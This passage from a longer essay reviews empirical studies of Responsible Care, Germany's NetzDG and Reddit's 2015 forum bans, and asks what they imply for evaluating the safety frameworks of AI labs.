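The main trade association of the US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in October 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. The code required every member to adopt more than 100 management practices. Members had to keep reducing waste and emissions, but each chose its own target. They also assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no member for falling short.

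King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the code with the Toxic Release Inventory, a public register of the listed chemicals that US plants above a certain size must report emitting. Their data cover 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. About 130 of the firms belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 by 1996. They used only the 246 chemicals that the register covered throughout, to keep the measure stable, and weighted each by its toxicity.

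King and Lenox ran a difference-in-differences on the yearly rate at which firms cut emissions. From 1990, that rate rose by 10.8 percentage points among non-members but only 1.7 points among members, giving an estimate of −9.1 points a year with a standard error of 3.8. The estimate was also negative and significant in the three other versions they ran. For 1990–96, they separately compared plants with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members again improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer significant once they allowed for fixed differences between firms. They are more confident that the code did not help than that it did harm.

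The −9.1 reflects faster improvement among non-members, while members improved about as fast as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards companies outside it. That would be a spillover, the term s in the earlier formula, and it would make the code look harmful even if it had reduced pollution across the industry. Total emissions did fall by nearly half over the period. The study also has only three years of data from before the code, which give little evidence of whether the two groups had been on parallel trends.

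Self-selection is another difficulty. The companies that joined were larger, better known and dirtier for their line of business. If dirty plants are also harder to clean up, members would have cut pollution more slowly than non-members regardless of the code's effect. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) addresses this with instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a company joins but do not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Some of these came from the company's other plants. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure on a plant in New Jersey may give Dow a reason to join, but it does not directly change emissions from a Dow plant in Louisiana. The argument fails if Dow passes cleaner technology from one plant to the other.

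The 2013 study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution in the whole sample fell by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase is equivalent to more than three years of that decline.

The earlier version, with 2,735 plants, found no significant average effect on pollution per employee, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. In estimates without the instruments, members seemed to pollute about 20% more per employee than non-members. With the instruments, the difference was only 3% to 5%. All the outcomes in that version date from 1990 or later, so it compares members with non-members during the programme and is not strictly a difference-in-differences. Neither version shows any sign of a sizeable reduction, but it is far less certain whether the code raised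 pollution, or by how much.

The result also depends on which harm researchers measure. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) applied a similar method to accidents at 2,963 plants and reached a more favourable conclusion about the same programme.

In 2002 the industry responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying that it had replaced the old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. By 2005 every member had to obtain independent certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King says in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve the programme. An estimate can evidently be useful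 to policymakers even when its exact size is in doubt.

### Germany's law on online hate speech

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) became law in October 2017. From 1 January 2018, large social media platforms faced fines of up to €50 million if they failed to promptly remove hateful posts that users had reported.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, collected tweets from 2016 to 2019 that contained the German word for "refugee". They scored all the tweets with the same algorithm, which estimates the share of people who would find a text toxic. They then compared users whose tweets had been among the most toxic quarter before the law with all other users. The two groups followed similar trends until the law took effect. The toxicity of the first group's tweets then fell by 19% of the average score. The fall was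 5% for followers of the far-right party AfD compared with other users.

The 5% figure is probably more trustworthy. Some users were in the most toxic quarter only because they were temporarily more toxic than usual, so their toxicity would have fallen afterwards even without the law. Prompts chosen because they once produced harmful replies have the same problem. Because the researchers selected these users on their toxicity over the whole period before the law, the drop would coincide with the law, and a check of earlier trends would miss it. The AfD comparison avoids this problem because it doesn't select users by how toxic they were.

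Both comparisons use a control group that the law also covered, so they show only how much more it changed some users than others. Andres and Slivko (2021), in *Combating Online Hate Speech*, used an untreated control group by comparing German Twitter with Twitter in Austria, where the law did not apply. According to Jiménez Durán and colleagues, the monthly volume of hateful tweets on migration and religion fell by about 2.5%. Andres and Slivko found no change in tweets on other topics, whereas Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that the most toxic users' tweets became milder overall, which may again reflect how the study selected those users.

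The researchers also looked for an effect on violence by comparing 4,466 German municipalities. They reasoned that the law should matter most where many people had been reading far-right content. After the law, anti-refugee hate crimes fell by a further 1% for each standard deviation more AfD Facebook followers per head. The federal election in September 2017, just before the law took effect, could have changed behaviour in the same places. With thousands of municipalities, the researchers could control for the AfD's vote share separately from its Facebook following, and the estimate stayed close to 1%.

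The study used a triple difference to test whether stricter moderation drove users away, comparing four regulated platforms with Amazon, Netflix and Wikipedia in Germany and 35 other countries. The regulated platforms gained about 8% more users than they otherwise would have. The standard errors are clustered by country, but only Germany had the law, so the estimate is probably less precise than it looks. The same problem would arise if only one lab adopted a safety policy. The estimate also doesn't show whether the most hateful users left for smaller sites.

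The same data offer weak evidence that the law's fines achieved something an earlier voluntary promise had not. In May 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube signed a code with the European Commission, agreeing to review reports of illegal content within 24 hours. The gap between AfD followers and other Twitter users did not visibly change until the law arrived more than a year later. The evidence is weak because the study was not designed to test the voluntary code.

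Some criticism concerns the law more than the estimates. Alkiviadou (2025), in *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, argues that the law endangers free expression by handing decisions about speech to private companies. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, accept that removing posts may distort debate. The tweet archive contains only posts that were not deleted, so the researchers could not count lawful posts that Twitter removed by mistake or distinguish deletions from changes in what people wrote. Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán, in *Moderating Without Censuring*, say it is unclear whether the findings apply to other settings.

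### Reddit's forum bans

In 2015 Reddit adopted an anti-harassment policy without a new law requiring it. It closed several forums under the policy, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and a forum devoted to racist abuse. In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017) followed 22,211 users of r/fatpeoplehate and 3,347 users of the racist forum. They matched each to a similar user of forums that stayed open, based on account age, number of posts and score from other users' votes.

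The study measured hate speech by counting words typical of the banned forums, leaving out those with common innocent uses. Among users who stayed on Reddit, the gap in hate speech between the banned forums' users and their matches shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and by 81% for the racist forum. With the unfiltered word lists, it shrank by 82% and 59%, respectively.

The matched users also helped to separate the effect of the bans from that of a protest. In July 2015, moderators shut down 2,278 forums after Reddit dismissed a popular employee, and activity fell across the site. Posting fell among both the banned forums' users and their matches, so the study attributes none of that decline to the bans.

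The study follows more than 25,000 users, but Reddit banned forums rather than users, so there are only two treated units. Chandrasekharan and colleagues allowed for this with a permutation test, repeatedly re-estimating the effect as if Reddit had banned two other forums. The drop for r/fatpeoplehate was larger than nearly all of these estimates, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. The test was possible because Reddit had many similar forums.

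About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate's users stopped posting on Reddit after the ban, compared with 10% of matched comparison users. Those who stayed moved to other forums, where the researchers found no significant rise in hate speech. But 1,536 usernames from r/fatpeoplehate also appeared on Voat, a rival site where a replacement forum had opened. The researchers conclude that the bans worked for Reddit but probably did not make the internet as a whole less hateful.

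The word lists may also exaggerate the improvement, because people who lose a forum may drop its slang without changing their views. In *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues treat such vocabulary as a sign of group membership, not a measure of harmful speech. They describe the evidence on forum bans as incomplete and mixed.

### Conditions that AI labs do not yet meet

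| Condition | Responsible Care | NetzDG | Reddit bans | AI safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units to compare | About 1,500 firms | 4,466 municipalities for hate crimes, but one treated country for platform use | Two banned forums and many similar ones | 12 companies with frameworks at the end of 2025 |
| Outcome data | Emissions that plants must report by law | Public tweets, and hate crime records drawn largely from police data | Nearly all public posts from 2015 | Incomplete incident records, and usage figures that labs choose to publish |
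| Policy date | October 1989 | October 2017, with fines from January 2018 | June and August 2015 | Known for each document, often unclear for the safeguards |
| Other changes | New equipment at different plants in different years | A federal election one month earlier | A site-wide protest that affected both groups | A new model, often within weeks |

Technical change also affected the chemical studies. King and Lenox note that a plant's emissions often stay flat for years and then drop when it installs a new process or a scrubber. A chatbot's behaviour can change in a similar way with a new model. The drops in emissions largely average out across thousands of plants that installed equipment at different times, but the changes from new models would not average out across a dozen labs.

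The precision of the estimate also depended on the number of firms. If the Responsible Care data had covered 12 firms instead of 1,500, with the same share of members and equally noisy emissions, the standard error would have grown about elevenfold, from 3.8 points to more than 40, and an estimate of −9.1 would have been indistinguishable from zero. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that a code's effect is hard to identify in concentrated industries because nearly all firms tend to adopt it at the same time. AI labs similarly adopted safety policies close together, around the Seoul and Paris summits.

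These cases give reason for some encouragement. Responsible Care had the weaknesses that critics find in safety frameworks, such as self-set targets and no penalty for missing them. Outsiders still tested it without the companies' cooperation and found no sign that it had reduced pollution, so the method can be used on voluntary codes. The Reddit study also shows that a comparison within one company can work when the company applies a rule to some groups and not others.

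The less encouraging reading is that the results depended mostly on unusually good data. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with elaborate reporting rules, and they warn that in many industries a study like theirs "would be almost impossible". Even with these data, estimates of the code's effect on pollution ranged from roughly zero to a 16% increase, depending on the sample and how the analysis handled self-selection.

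For AI labs, the timing of mandatory reporting may be the hardest condition to reproduce. Chemical plants had to start reporting their emissions two years before Responsible Care began, so researchers had data from before the program. But California's reporting duty began only after the largest labs had adopted their frameworks.
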